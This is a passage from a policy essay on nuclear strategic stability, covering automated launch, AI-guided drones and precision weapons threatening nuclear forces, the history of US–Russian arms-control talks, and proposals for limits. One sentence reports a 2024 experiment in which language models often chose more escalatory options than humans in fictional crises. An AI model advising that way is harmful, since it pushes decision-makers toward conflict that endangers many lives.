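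North Korea has gone furthest in public, adopting a law in 2022 that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. The fear behind this law has a real basis, since South Korea openly plans to attack the North's leadership with conventional missiles in a war. However, "automatically" may only mean that officers would follow orders prepared in advance, and the law may be meant mostly as a warning. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that a revised constitution the North published in November 2026 strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over nuclear forces. As the decision to launch depends more on Kim, an attacker gains more by killing him, so a plan for automatic retaliation becomes more useful.

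A government might also automate nuclear launch for reasons other than fear of a disarming strike. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could help an aggressor by making its threat to start a nuclear war more believable, since carrying out the threat would no longer depend on a person who wants to live. They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to intervene. Some respondents read a vague threat, some read an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that a computer would carry out.

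In the survey experiment, explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made respondents more willing to back down. Automation strengthened the effect further, but the paper describes this part of the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, unlike the politicians, thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely. Reading about a threat in a survey is very different from facing one, so the experiment is better evidence that a government might be tempted to automate than that the threat would work.

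Horowitz suggests that autocrats may also want automation because they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their interest in automation could come from fear of their own officers as well as fear of the United States.

### Larger arsenals

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examine autonomy in conventional systems with "counterforce potential", meaning sensors and weapons that could help find and destroy nuclear forces. They argue that such systems could push both sides towards escalation. The state that has them may feel bold enough to attack, while its opponent may feel pressure to fire first, or may build more nuclear weapons and widen the conditions under which it would use them.

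Chernavskikh and Palayer do not think AI will make large, varied arsenals vulnerable in the near term. They are more concerned about smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. They also think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is expanding its arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

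China has not explained its build-up, and there are plausible reasons for it besides fear of a disarming strike, including the wish for great-power status, American missile defences and a possible war over Taiwan. Its new silos are ambiguous evidence of that fear. A country that feared accurate conventional missiles might not be expected to build more than 300 silos in known locations. But an attacker would have to hit all of them even if only some held missiles, and missiles in silos are well suited to launch on warning.

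A larger arsenal can also add some stability. If 5 per cent of China's warheads survived an attack, 30 would remain from an arsenal of 600, but 75 from one of 1,500. The build-up may lead the United States to build more weapons too, while giving both countries less reason to fire first in a crisis.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would succeed frightens the defender but also discourages the attacker. If a strike has a 10 per cent chance of disarming Russia, Russian leaders may fear that chance, but American leaders have to consider the 90 per cent chance of failure. Horowitz similarly argues that so much could go wrong in a strike on all of a country's mobile launchers that an attacker would probably hesitate.

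AI can also help the defender. In the earlier example of an ICBM attack, the leader had five minutes to decide, but would have seven if software cut the officers' assessment of the warning from three minutes to one. Governments could also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own command systems. Horowitz adds that uncrewed aircraft or submarines able to stay deployed for months could make a small arsenal harder to destroy.

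The warning software would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones, and tired officers might stop questioning it. AI advisers could also make leaders more aggressive. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human players did in fictional crises. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the result doesn't show how current ones behave, but it is a reason to test them.

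Military organisations have strong reasons to be careful with such tools, because they want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. The United States has committed to keeping a human involved in every step critical to a nuclear launch decision. While the B-21 bomber was being developed, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board. Russia's Poseidon is a large exception, since it would reportedly operate on its own after launch.

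Leaders and officers have also been cautious in real incidents. Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 satellite warning false, and Moscow did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars and bombers. These cases are encouraging, but they are limited evidence, because if caution had failed even once on a large scale, there might be no one left to study it.

Fear of a disarming strike can lead a state to build safer forces, such as mobile missiles. RUSI reports that the Soviet defence minister Andrei Grechko opposed the mobile SS-20 because deploying it would signal a willingness to absorb a first strike instead of striking first. Mobile missiles are stabilising for that reason. Russia's new mobile missile, the Oreshnik, may similarly give its leaders more time to decide. But they would have to disperse the launchers in a crisis, which could look like preparation for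 an attack.

Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists could both be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. The early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous. He also expects governments confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. If so, the states most afraid of a disarming strike would adopt the least safe systems.

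### What evidence could decide

Horowitz acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles whether fear of a disarming strike is itself destabilising. Such fear has never led to nuclear war, so researchers can only study the steps that might lead to one.

Comparisons between countries can easily become circular. Russia built Perimeter and Poseidon despite having one of the two largest arsenals in the world. This looks like evidence against Horowitz's prediction, unless Russia feels insecure despite its arsenal. Citing Poseidon as proof of that insecurity would assume the prediction being tested. Researchers need separate evidence of fear, such as archives, private conversations or RUSI's count of journal articles. They also need to compare countries with similar political systems, because North Korea is both vulnerable and an autocracy, and either could explain its behaviour.

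RUSI names some steps Russia could take that would be harder to explain as a pursuit of prestige. Russia could move warheads out of central storage so that crews could fit them to missiles faster, prepare its attack submarines to carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, or put a nuclear weapon in space. Researchers could also learn more by repeating the wargame designed by Schneider and colleagues with conventional missiles and drones in place of the cyber attack, and by varying separately how vulnerable the players are and how vulnerable they think they are.

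The United States used a large share of its long-range missiles in the war with Iran, so for now it is less able to attack Russia's forces with conventional weapons. This makes it possible to test whether Russian fear depends on current American capability. If it does, Russian articles about counterforce should become rarer until the stockpile recovers. If they don't become rarer, Russian officers are probably worried about what they expect America to build, and evidence about its present weapons will do little to reassure them.

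## Conventional strike weapons in US–Russian arms-control talks

If Russian officers mainly fear what the United States may build next, an agreement on future weapons might reassure them more than evidence about current ones. Russia has objected to American conventional strike weapons since the 2000s and has asked for talks that cover them. The United States has mostly refused to negotiate about them and instead asked for limits on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

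### Prompt global strike

The dispute began in 2006, when the Bush administration asked Congress to pay for conventional warheads on 24 Trident missiles, which American submarines otherwise carry for nuclear war. This was an early form of prompt global strike, the planned ability to hit any point on earth within an hour. The administration intended it for use against terrorists and small hostile states. But radar does not show what kind of warhead an approaching missile carries, and President Putin warned that May that launching a conventionally armed Trident could provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Congress refused to fund the Trident plan, largely because it also worried that a conventional missile could be mistaken for a nuclear one.

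The Pentagon then put more effort into boost-glide weapons, which fly too low for Russian warning radars to confirm an attack in time. Arbatov (2013), in *New Global Strike Systems Create Serious Problems for Russia*, thought this would make the gliders dangerous if the United States deployed many hundreds of them.

Arbatov also asked how Russia should respond if conventional weapons of any speed were destroying its missiles. Nuclear retaliation would bring a devastating American reply, but holding back would mean losing the missiles. He called this the biggest strategic issue worrying Russian analysts. He added that existing agreements no longer addressed such problems, and that specialists in both countries should design new agreements instead of "wringing hands" about Russia being surrounded.

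### What New START counted

By then the two countries had already dealt with a small part of the problem. New START, which they signed in April 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In its preamble, the two governments declared themselves "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability". (SLBMs are submarine-launched ballistic missiles.)

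Unlike the preamble, the treaty's counting rules were binding, and they covered every warhead on a deployed ballistic missile, whether nuclear or conventional. If the United States had been at its limit and had put four conventional warheads on each of 24 Tridents, it would have had to remove 96 nuclear warheads elsewhere, about 6 per cent of its allowance. Arming 200 missiles in the same way would have used up more than half of the allowance. The treaty therefore left room for a small conventional force of this kind, but a large one would have required the United States to give up much of its deployed nuclear force.

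The rules did not extend to most of the weapons that now worry either side.

| Weapon | Did New START count it? |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile of intercontinental range with conventional warheads | yes, both the missile and its warheads |
| Avangard, Russia's nuclear glider | yes, because it uses an existing type of ICBM |
| Conventional glider on a new type of rocket | disputed |
| Conventional cruise missile | no |
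| Conventional attack drone | no |
| Missile-defence interceptor | no |
| Shorter-range nuclear weapon | no |

The dispute over gliders arose because the treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which a glider does not do. The Obama administration said that future conventional weapons outside the treaty's definitions would not count as new strategic arms. Russia did not accept this, but it could at least raise the matter in the commission the treaty had set up for such questions.

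The treaty counted a conventional weapon that the United States never deployed, but not the cruise missiles it bought by the thousands. In their studies of silos, Miasnikov and Snyder both treated cruise missiles as the more serious threat.

### The "security equation"

After New START, Russia asked for talks on a much wider range of weapons. Its diplomats called this a new "security equation", which would include all nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive weapons that affect strategic stability, including conventional precision weapons and American missile defences.

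In a report for the PIR Center in Moscow, *Pursuing Enhanced Strategic Stability Through Russia-U.S. Dialogue*, Margoev (2019) traces how the US and Russian definitions of strategic stability moved apart. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it narrowly, as "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". They agreed to pursue it by balancing offensive and defensive arms, putting fewer warheads on each missile and favouring weapons that could survive an attack. In 2016 Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, signed a statement under which stability also required states to stay out of one another's politics and to show restraint in enlarging alliances. The same year, an advisory board to the US State Department kept the Cold War meaning but proposed treating all nuclear weapons as strategic.

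Each side's new definition of stability suited its own agenda. The American definition included Russia's short-range nuclear weapons but left out cruise missiles with conventional warheads. The Russian definition could cover almost anything, including NATO expansion. Margoev, writing from a Russian institute, criticized Moscow's position, objecting that stability in this sense would be almost unachievable. He called for a narrow definition with technical measures.

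### The Strategic Stability Dialogue of 2021

The wider agenda received its most serious consideration in 2021. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to restart official talks, called the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Biden said afterwards that the talks would work towards controlling dangerous new weapons that "reduce the times of response", but did not name them. A week before the summit, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said that the talks must cover "nuclear and non-nuclear and offensive and defensive weapons", as Reif and Bugos (2021) report in *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*.

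Delegations met in Geneva on 28 July and 30 September. Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, led the American side with Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the Russian side. At the July meeting, the Russians raised American missile defences, and the Americans gave their usual answer that the defences were meant for Iranian and North Korean missiles. A senior State Department official told reporters that the two sides had also touched on space, cyberspace policy and the strategic implications of artificial intelligence (Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*).

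In September the delegations set up two working groups. The Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control would consider what might follow New START. Ryabkov said the Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects would deal with technical aspects of the two arsenals and with "each other's actions", according to TASS's *Russia, US agree to set up two working groups on strategic stability*. He said one group would handle concepts and theories and the other practical matters.

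Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, expected that the practical group might discuss tactical nuclear weapons and long-range precision weapons, including hypersonic ones. That group would then have dealt with both sides' main complaints.

The group's title was a modest success for Moscow. In 2020, under the Trump administration, the two countries had formed groups on nuclear warheads and doctrine, on verification, and on space, and none was an obvious place to discuss cruise missiles. The phrase "strategic effects" describes what a weapon can do, whether or not it is nuclear, so it covers a conventional missile that can disable a silo. But the Americans had agreed only to discuss such missiles and had not offered to limit them.

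### Why the dialogue stopped

Progress was slow even before the war. Ryabkov said after the September meeting that the two sides had "only a few points of convergence", and called the American ideas "immature at this stage" because Washington was still reviewing its nuclear policy. The Americans had hoped to hold a third round by the end of the year, but it slipped to early 2022. In early December Ryabkov said work on the groups' agendas was still under way.

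On 15 December Russia gave the United States a draft treaty on European security and a draft agreement for NATO. The Arms Control Association notes that these included a ban on stationing ground-launched intermediate-range missiles where they could hit the other side. The ban would have covered both conventional and nuclear missiles. NATO officials rejected the draft agreement, but the White House said it was willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft treaty. Sherman and Ryabkov met again in Geneva on 10 January 2022, mainly to discuss Russia's demands.

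The United States suspended the dialogue because Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The talks ended after about seven months, before the working groups had shown whether they could agree on anything.

Washington later tried to separate nuclear arms control from the war. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered talks without preconditions. Lavrov rejected the offer the following January because of American support for Ukraine.

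### Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons

Non-strategic nuclear weapons, also called tactical, are designed for shorter ranges than ICBMs and the other weapons that New START limited. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Knox 2026), cites estimates of 1,477 such warheads for Russia and 200 for the United States. This imbalance helps explain why Washington wants a treaty that covers all warheads. In 2021 Jenkins also listed as US goals limits on Russia's new intercontinental weapons, preservation of the New START limits, and measures to reduce nuclear risks with China.

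Moscow replied that the United States would first have to withdraw its own tactical weapons from Europe, where it keeps about 100 bombs. Moscow also wanted Britain and France in any wider talks if China was to take part.

CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* describes the resulting deadlock. It summarises four Track 2 discussions that CSIS and the PIR Center held in November and December 2020 among experts and former officials who did not speak for their governments. Washington would not negotiate on missile defence or conventional precision weapons until Moscow was willing to discuss its non-strategic nuclear weapons, while Moscow insisted on agreeing a broad agenda before negotiating on any single item. According to CSIS, each country "views its own unrestricted capabilities as hedges against the other's".

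The Russian participants said their country needed tactical weapons because NATO was stronger in conventional forces, and that Russia kept them in depots far from Europe. The Americans answered that Russia had announced moving some to Kaliningrad and Crimea, and that it had far more than it needed to deter NATO. They also asked why Russia still worried about missile defence when it had hypersonic weapons designed to get past it. The Russians replied that current American defences might not upset the balance, but no one could say how good future ones would be.

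The obvious bargain would be hard to reach, because it trades limits on Russia's tactical warheads for limits on precision missiles that the United States uses constantly. Russia's warheads are in storage, and it could give up several hundred without changing how it fights its present war. The United States used a large share of its long-range missiles in the war with Iran, and a ceiling meant to reassure Russia would also restrict what it could use in the Persian Gulf or the Pacific. A ceiling on American missiles alone would not fully reassure Russia either, because countries from Poland to Japan are buying the same missiles.

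Inspection would be difficult too. New START's inspectors counted warheads on deployed missiles, but a limit on tactical weapons would require them to count warheads in storage. Some of the CSIS participants suggested that scientists from both countries could work on methods for counting stored warheads. The participants also doubted that the US Senate would approve a treaty covering so many kinds of weapon.

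### What experts discussed unofficially

Two other Track 2 exchanges dealt more directly with attacks on nuclear forces. Margoev's report came out of a working group that the PIR Center and an American institute in Monterey had run since 2017. The group included Alexei Arbatov and Robert Einhorn, a former American official. Two serving Russian diplomats were also members, so the group was a little closer to the Russian government than most Track 2 talks.

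The report lists prompt global strike and hypersonic gliders among the topics for official talks. It also recommends restricting weapons that threaten the survival of either side's strategic forces or command systems, an idea it credits to a paper by Arbatov. The restriction would apply to any weapon that could pose such a threat, nuclear or conventional, fast or slow. Margoev adds that perceptions of threat influence both countries' policies more than their actual capabilities do.

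The other exchange brought together four retired generals from each country for four online meetings in 2020 and 2021. The Americans included Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's former supreme commander in Europe, and the Russians included Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces. Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues (2022) summarise the discussions in *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue*, a report from the Stimson Center in Washington. They warn that precision weapons able to hit nuclear forces and command facilities could lower the threshold for nuclear use and create incentives to strike first. They add that both countries are developing such weapons.

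These three exchanges overlap, so they are not independent samples of Russian opinion. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who had run the defence ministry's treaties department, took part in the Monterey group and the generals' meetings and co-wrote the CSIS report. The PIR Center organised two of the three exchanges. The agreement across all three that precision weapons belong on the agenda may therefore reflect the views of a fairly small circle.

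### Who brought in drones and AI

The idea that AI-guided drones could attack missiles and command posts came from experts, not governments. Published accounts of the official talks include several elements of this idea but do not combine them. The American and Russian delegations touched on AI in July 2021, but the State Department official who said so did not mention drones or attacks on nuclear forces. That September, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the alliance wanted arms control to include autonomous platforms and artificial intelligence, but he was speaking about new technology in general and did not warn of a disarming strike.

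The Track 2 reports come closer to linking autonomous weapons with attacks on nuclear forces. Margoev mentions neither drones nor AI. One agenda proposed to CSIS would have put long-range precision weapons in one set of talks, the targets that need protection in another, and cyber defence and "automation" in a third. The Stimson report treats autonomous systems, AI and precision strikes on nuclear forces as separate topics in consecutive paragraphs. It objects to fully autonomous weapons in general and advises against using AI to control nuclear weapons, but it does not say that autonomous weapons might be used to destroy nuclear forces.

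An appendix by Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who once headed a defence ministry research institute, shows that experts were discussing the danger from AI by early 2022. Some thought that AI, hypersonic weapons and constant surveillance from space could undermine nuclear retaliation, a view Dvorkin rejects.

Western academics had linked autonomy to disarming strikes earlier. In 2019 Horowitz and his colleagues examined how autonomy might aid such a strike, and Kallenborn argued that autonomous vehicles could help carry one out, but neither was reporting a Russian demand.

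Russia's government has since shown concern about drones in other ways. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine lists a mass launch of drones across the border among the attacks that might justify nuclear use. In October 2026 Ryabkov called on Russia and its partners to redouble their efforts to stop weapons and drone technology from spreading out of Ukraine (RIA Novosti). He was concerned with who obtains drones and did not propose that the United States limit its own.

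### Disagreements among Russian specialists

Dvorkin, who also disagreed with his government about AI, wrote that Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers would guarantee deterrence for the foreseeable future, whatever the United States did with missile defence or conventional precision weapons. He therefore thought Russia did not need Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, or Burevestnik, its nuclear-powered cruise missile. He saw no realistic scenario in which Burevestnik would add to deterrence, and thought Russia should freeze work on Poseidon if it became an obstacle to a treaty.

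In 2013, Arbatov had called the question of how Russia would respond to a large conventional attack a serious dilemma. Dvorkin gave a simpler answer, writing that under Russian doctrine such an attack by the United States would bring nuclear retaliation, so neither side could sensibly start a full-scale conventional war. That makes the conventional threat less alarming if Washington believes Russia would retaliate.

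Pavel Zolotarev, another retired general in the Stimson talks, was more worried. He argued that NATO's plans for precision strikes on important Russian infrastructure, combined with missile defences in Europe, would increase the risk of nuclear war. He also called the deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe unacceptable. The two generals' views are largely compatible, since Dvorkin was asking whether Russia could still retaliate and Zolotarev was asking how a local war might become nuclear. But they have different implications for arms control. Moscow can accept a nuclear treaty that leaves out precision weapons if Dvorkin is right, though such a treaty would miss much of the danger if Zolotarev is right.

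Others agree with Dvorkin on the technical question. The PIR Center's later study found that existing US conventional weapons could not disarm Russia, and Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, has publicly dismissed the danger. Russian diplomats have nonetheless pressed for limits on these weapons.

### Sincere fear or bargaining tactic?

One explanation is that the demand is mainly a bargaining tactic. A government that does not want to discuss its tactical nuclear weapons can insist on an agenda that includes every weapon, so that there is always another item to settle first. Russia also accepted nuclear limits without getting limits on cruise missiles in return when it signed New START in 2010 and when it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same.

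Russia's treatment of the treaty in between supports the same conclusion. When it suspended its participation in 2023, it cited "the conflict in Ukraine or other hostile Western actions". Knox concludes that Moscow was using the treaty to pressure Washington over Ukraine and had not rejected arms control as such. Russia stopped providing data and notifications but said it would keep to the limits, and the United States found no sign of large-scale activity above them.

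There is also good evidence that the fear is real. Russian officers were writing about a conventional disarming strike long before the subject was useful in any negotiation, and RUSI found that they wrote about counterforce attacks more often after 2019. Those articles appeared in a professional military journal, so they were probably not meant to influence American diplomats. Russia has also spent heavily on weapons meant to survive a first strike or get past missile defences, although Dvorkin thinks some of this money was wasted.

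Moscow's willingness to accept purely nuclear limits is weaker evidence than it appears that its objections to conventional strike weapons are a bargaining tactic. Russian planners worry most about an attack that combines conventional and nuclear weapons, and a ceiling on warheads limits the nuclear part. By Knox's figures, the United States could add about 1,830 warheads from its reserves to its deployed forces, and Russia about 1,110. If Russia fears a combined attack, it would have good reason to keep the ceiling even if it could get nothing else. Putin's 2025 offer also required the United States to avoid steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence", a condition vague enough to include new missile defences or strike weapons.

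The 2025 offer shows that Moscow does not regard the security equation as indivisible. Ryabkov had made the same point in 2021, when he suggested a package of linked agreements with different legal status. Russia would like limits on conventional weapons, but it has not made them a condition for every other limit.

Arbatov (2016), in *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation*, makes an observation that supports both readings. American strategists debated for decades whether it was wise to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Arbatov writes that the Soviet Union and Russia had no such debate, and that their planners took the value of counterforce weapons for granted. Officers who would want such weapons themselves can easily believe that the Americans are building them for the same purpose. But their view also means that Moscow objects to a capability it would like to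 have. Arbatov notes that political leaders have made the military give up some of these weapons for a treaty, as when the first START agreement halved Russia's heavy ICBMs.

Fear probably explains much of what Moscow demands, but since 2022 its willingness to talk has depended mainly on American policy towards Ukraine. American offers to limit precision weapons might therefore improve the terms of a future agreement, but they would probably not be enough to start negotiations.

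Washington's position also reflects both security concerns and negotiating tactics. It has good reasons to worry about Russia's 1,477 tactical warheads, and insisting on discussing them first has let it avoid discussing its own missiles.

### After New START

President Trump said Putin's 2025 offer sounded "like a good idea to me". The United States had not accepted it by January 2026, and the treaty expired the following month. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limited the two countries' strategic nuclear forces. The rule that counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles expired with the treaty, and Russia lost the commission where it could have raised questions about new American weapons.

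Ryabkov said in June 2026 that older agreements about ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises were still in place, that Russia did not intend to dismantle them, and that the hotlines still worked (Vesti). These arrangements help prevent either side from mistaking a missile test for an attack. As Ryabkov described them, they do not cover cruise missiles or drones.

Russian statements about new talks have varied from month to month. In June Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. But he said that no dialogue was under way and that the United States would first have to make noticeable changes in its policy towards Russia, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He also repeated the demand to include Britain and France. In August he described Russia as open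 to dialogue (RIA Novosti).

On 20 October he said that Moscow did not see the conditions in place for resuming talks. The same day, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the two countries needed to resume them (RIA Novosti). The two statements are compatible if Moscow wants talks in principle but not on the present terms. They also allow Moscow to appear willing without committing to a date.

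Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint declaration, they said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention conventional strike weapons, drones or AI. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that it was good to have AI guardrails, but he did not describe this as an agreement with Russia or connect it with nuclear forces.

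The next day Ryabkov said the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti). He also said it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing (Kommersant), restating the old demand for a wider agenda. He did not say which new weapons he meant. He may have meant drones, hypersonic missiles or weapons in space.

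## Proposals to reduce the danger by agreement or by protection

Ryabkov's wider agenda would need proposals specific enough to negotiate, and specialists outside government have drafted most of the existing ones. Some would limit the weapons that could be used in a disarming strike, and others would limit what states may attack. A state can also protect its own forces without anyone's consent, but this may alarm its rivals.

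### Limits on precision weapons

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher in Moscow, outlined one of the broadest limits in Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich's *Future of arms control* (2021), a pair of separately written papers. The limit would cover fast, accurate missiles with ranges of several hundred kilometres or more, whatever warheads they carried. Stefanovich thought governments would not agree to destroy such useful weapons, so he proposed limiting how many each side has and where it keeps them. The two sides could start by formally accepting some of their existing deployments and consider reductions later. Russia, China and the United States might also agree to cap the number of missiles or launch platforms in a particular region.

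A regional limit would mainly give the defender time to respond. By Miasnikov's figures, an attacker with very accurate cruise missiles would need about 250 of them to attack Russia's silos. If a treaty allowed only 100 within range, the attacker would have to bring in 150 more, and Russia could disperse its mobile launchers when it noticed the buildup. But ships can arrive within days and cargo aircraft within hours, and the attacker would not have to disclose what they were carrying. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a limit on "high-speed" weapons covered the Tomahawk, which is slow but central to the case that silos are vulnerable.

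Stefanovich expected intelligence agencies to notice any large change in deployments, but left open how limits would be verified. In the other paper, the retired general Evgeny Buzhinskiy warned that checking limits on so many kinds of weapon would be "enormously difficult, if at all possible". Russia would gain more from such limits than the United States, which has more of these missiles and relies on moving them between regions.

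*Focusing the Message* (Kvartalnov, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2021) proposes keeping nuclear warheads off hypersonic missiles, and probably off other new weapons that don't follow a ballistic path, and storing nuclear and conventional weapons at separate sites. Inspectors could measure the radiation from randomly chosen warheads, using equipment that conceals design secrets. If a depot held 200 warheads and ten were secretly nuclear, testing 20 would give inspectors about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The paper calls a total ban on new long-range conventional weapons "hardly feasible" and does not propose a cap on their numbers.

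Gottemoeller made a similar suggestion in *Nuclear Deterrence Is Changing—So Must Diplomacy* (Freedom Frequency, September 2026). She wants China, Britain and France to promote a ban on nuclear warheads for short- and intermediate-range missiles and drones, with exceptions for states that need them.

Both proposals would make a government less likely to mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Neither would prevent a conventional attack on nuclear forces, because a cruise missile that could disable a silo would comply with both. An attacker might be more willing to use missiles that its enemy knew were conventional.

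Kvartalnov and colleagues also suggest a ceiling on American missile defences of perhaps 100 or 200 strategic interceptors. They chose numbers that the United States is unlikely to exceed anyway, so that it could reassure Russia without giving up much. But a ceiling that high may not reassure Russia. In the earlier example of a conventional strike that left 18 Russian launchers with 54 warheads, about 30 warheads would get past today's 44 interceptors. On the same assumptions, about 13 would get past 100 interceptors, and only three would get past 200.

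Exchanging information would be easier than agreeing on a ceiling. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former American nuclear official, for each side to declare its planned interceptor deployments for about ten years and give about three years' notice of any change. *No Losers* (Perkovich) lists a comparable idea for long-range missiles on ships and submarines, under which the United States and Russia would exchange confidential totals twice a year and five-year forecasts once a year. These exchanges would not remove any weapons, but they would give Russian planners better figures than worst-case guesses, if the planners believed them.

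### Why drones are harder to count

Small drones would be harder for inspectors to count than missile silos, which are large, stay in one place, have only one use and belong to few countries. A small drone fits in a box, and the same factory can supply farmers, film crews and soldiers. Even if inspectors counted 99.9 per cent of the 4.5 million small drones that Ukrainian companies were making each year by 2025, they would miss 4,500, nearly 40 times as many as Ukraine smuggled into Russia for Spider's Web.

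Counting drones would not reveal which ones were autonomous. Scharre and Lamberth explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one. Even if a state let inspectors examine its software, it could install a different version after they left. Continuous monitoring or functions built permanently into the hardware might eventually solve this, but both would require technical progress. Inspection could also expose weaknesses that an enemy might exploit.

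One alternative is to limit features that outsiders can see, such as size, range and payload. States worried about swarms could ban all armed small drones, however intelligent they were. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. But armies that have watched the war in Ukraine are unlikely to give up small drones. A payload limit could cover missiles heavy enough to threaten silos, but it would miss drones that can damage a mobile launcher. A range limit would not have covered the short-range drones used in Spider's Web.

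Scharre and Lamberth also consider controls on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Such controls might slow an attempt to analyse satellite images of a whole country, but they would do less to restrict recognition software on a single drone, which needs much less computing power.

Perkovich accepts that there may be no way to verify limits on AI and small drones that rival states would tolerate. This does not greatly worry him, because he thinks missiles and other weapons that physically destroy their targets threaten nuclear forces more. The evidence on silos supports him, but his argument is weaker for mobile launchers, which are vulnerable to the drones and software that are hardest to control.

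### Limiting what states do

Péczeli argues that governments should restrict the most dangerous uses of technologies they cannot count. Other states can often observe how a weapon is used even if they can't inspect its software. The 2023 American declaration on military AI calls for states to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict conventional attacks on nuclear forces.

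Limits on how states fight have a mixed record. Scharre and Lamberth note that early twentieth-century states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but restraint collapsed in wartime because the rules proved impractical. Simple rules such as "no gas" worked better. Armies at war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in the same way. Nuclear states have good reason for that fear, but a rule protecting their nuclear systems would be simple only if those systems were separate from conventional ones.

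### A pledge not to attack nuclear forces

In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) makes the proposal that deals most directly with drone swarms. Klare would ban cyber and missile attacks on nuclear command systems and adopt measures to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines and mobile ICBMs. These binding rules would come only after unofficial meetings, government talks and voluntary steps.

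Others have proposed narrower pledges. Perkovich lists one from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, under which the United States and Russia would not strike each other's nuclear command and warning systems in a conventional war. Péczeli proposes one that would cover only cyber operations but protect nuclear forces as well as command systems. She admits that it would be hard to verify and would rely on the threat of a response in kind. That response would be a second attack on a nuclear command system, which is what the pledge is meant to prevent.

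A pledge would do little to stop a government that had decided to disarm its enemy, since one willing to risk nuclear war would be unlikely to keep a promise. It could do more to prevent the incidental attacks that worry Acton. A commander who wanted to destroy a warning radar for a small conventional advantage would need a strong enough reason to break the pledge. Each day that both sides left such radars alone would also be modest evidence that neither was preparing a disarming strike.

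An agreement that India and Pakistan negotiated in 1988 is a partial precedent. Each promises not to attack the other's declared civilian nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them. Each side gives up little by promising this, because the facilities have known locations and do not take part in the fighting. The agreement doesn't protect nuclear forces. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to the SIPRI Yearbook, as quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

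The list would also be the hardest part of the agreement to copy. A list of mobile launchers and their positions would be a target list, so a pledge would have to protect all such launchers wherever they were. A list of hidden command posts would be almost as dangerous to the state that disclosed it.

Satellites are better suited to this approach because rivals can already track them. Brooks has proposed that the United States and Russia exchange lists of the satellites whose loss might look like preparation for a first strike. Péczeli describes a related proposal from the Carnegie Endowment to keep American, Russian and Chinese satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites. Each country could watch for violations, and the distance would give it some time to react.

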